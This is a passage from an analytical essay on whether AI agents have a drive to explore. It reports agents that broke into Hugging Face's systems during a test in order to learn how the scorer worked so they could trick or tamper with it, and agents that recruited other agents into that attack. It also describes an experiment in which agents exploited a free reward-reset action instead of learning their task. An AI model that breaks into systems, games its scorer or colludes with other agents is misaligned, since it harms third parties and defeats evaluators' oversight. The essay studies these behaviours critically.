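A lasting drive to explore could harm people because the agent's investigations would use time, computing power and access that people want for other purposes. Byrnes's AGI that studies the shapes of clouds forever is an extreme example. How much people would lose depends on how strong the drive is and whether it can be satisfied.

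A strong drive to explore can take little time from users' work if it satiates. Imagine an agent that divides 100 hours of computing a day between its users' work, which it values at 1 an hour, and its own investigations. If there is always more work to do, the agent never investigates when it values investigation at 0.9 an hour, and does nothing else when it values it at 1.1. But if it values investigation at 2 an hour for the first three hours of the day and at nothing after that, the users get 97 hours, even though the drive is stronger than before.

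Even a weak drive can do harm. If the work runs out after 80 hours, the agent with the weaker drive will spend the other 20 on its investigations, even if it values them at only 0.01 an hour. Those investigations might include reading people's private files. That would harm those people a great deal, but the agent would give up nothing it cares about. People in the experiments cut back on buying useless information as the price rose, but they were paying that price themselves. A weak drive is safe only if the agent's other values take into account the harm its exploring does to everyone else.

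Satiation has limits too. An agent can't gain much by exploiting a reward that is soon used up, so one might expect such a reward to be safe. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with an agent that had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the thing in question. The sum of the squares of the three needs is called the drive, D, and the agent's intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode of T steps, the agent collects

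(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can never be negative, so the agent can't collect more than 0.75 whatever it does.

The task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer gave some of the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero without penalty. Across four settings, agents without this action learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it in 2 of 80. In one setting, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiable reward raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well cut it to 1.

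The agents were not maximising their reward. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, completed the task and earned at least 1.46 in total, about twice what the trained agents earned. Their behaviour had stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that an agent pressing buttons almost at random already collects nearly all of the satiable reward, so its rare successes at the task have little influence on what it learns. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored task completion in all 20 runs, but subtracting 0.01 did so in only 3.

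Metoyer states that the paper makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards. The designer wrote the reward in this case, and it did harm by preventing the agents from learning, so the results don't show how a satiable drive inside a trained agent would behave. They do undermine the general idea that a capped reward can't displace a task. A small penalty solved the problem, which is mildly encouraging, though someone has to know what to penalize.

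Making curiosity satiable may also defeat its purpose. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs if the need grew slowly and in none if it grew faster. With an ordinary novelty bonus, they solved it in 17.

A cap on the total reward also doesn't limit how much the agent does. Suppose a single need grows from 0 to 0.1 every day and the agent satisfies it every evening. D rises and falls by 0.01 each day, so the agent gains nothing overall, but it has to act every day for as long as it runs. Some of Metoyer's agents went to similar extremes without any reset action. When their needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 ended up picking up the key over and over. In a second task, only one of 80 agents was still doing this by the end of training, and that agent still completed the task.

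### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI, which were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill separately, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They judged that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

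These capable agents sought information at other people's expense, the sort of conduct premise 4 predicts. Testing for a drive means finding out whether they would have wanted the information even if it had been useless to them.

They evidently thought it was useful. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they were looking for another way to pass. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had included no such check, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had. The information was therefore less useful than they supposed, but seeking it was still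 strategic given what they believed.

One agent that assigned work to many of the others had hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When the others found none, it seemed to lose interest. A strategist would behave this way, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues point out that the agent may have just finished or run out of budget.

Other behaviour looks more like a sacrifice for knowledge, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the group. But the agents that recruited them often picked ones with little budget left, and told at least one of them that it had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others. An agent that believed this would expect to lose little by getting the information and to help others with it.

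The agents also wrote with great excitement when they discovered one another. A person who wrote like that might well be curious, but the discovery brought the agents closer to passing the test, and they gave up nothing by expressing excitement.

An exploratory strategy is enough to explain all of this. That doesn't rule out a drive, because an agent with a drive to explore and one that explores only as a strategy act alike whenever the information seems worth the effort. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also left much of the reading to AI agents running a model that had taken part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already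 called for investigations of such incidents to examine the motives behind them and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

The incident is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Hundreds of agents with different tasks went after the same information, but they all wanted a passing score from the same kind of scorer, and the thesis is about agents whose final goals are very different. The incident is better evidence that information-seeking can do serious harm even when agents don't value information for its own sake. A drive to explore would add to the danger mainly in cases where an agent that sought information only to achieve another goal would have stopped.

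The record contains no clear case of that kind, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. An experimenter could let a similar agent continue after telling it that its score was final and that no other agent would take the test. If the agent still gave up something it valued to find out how the scorer worked, a strategy for passing the test would no longer explain that choice.
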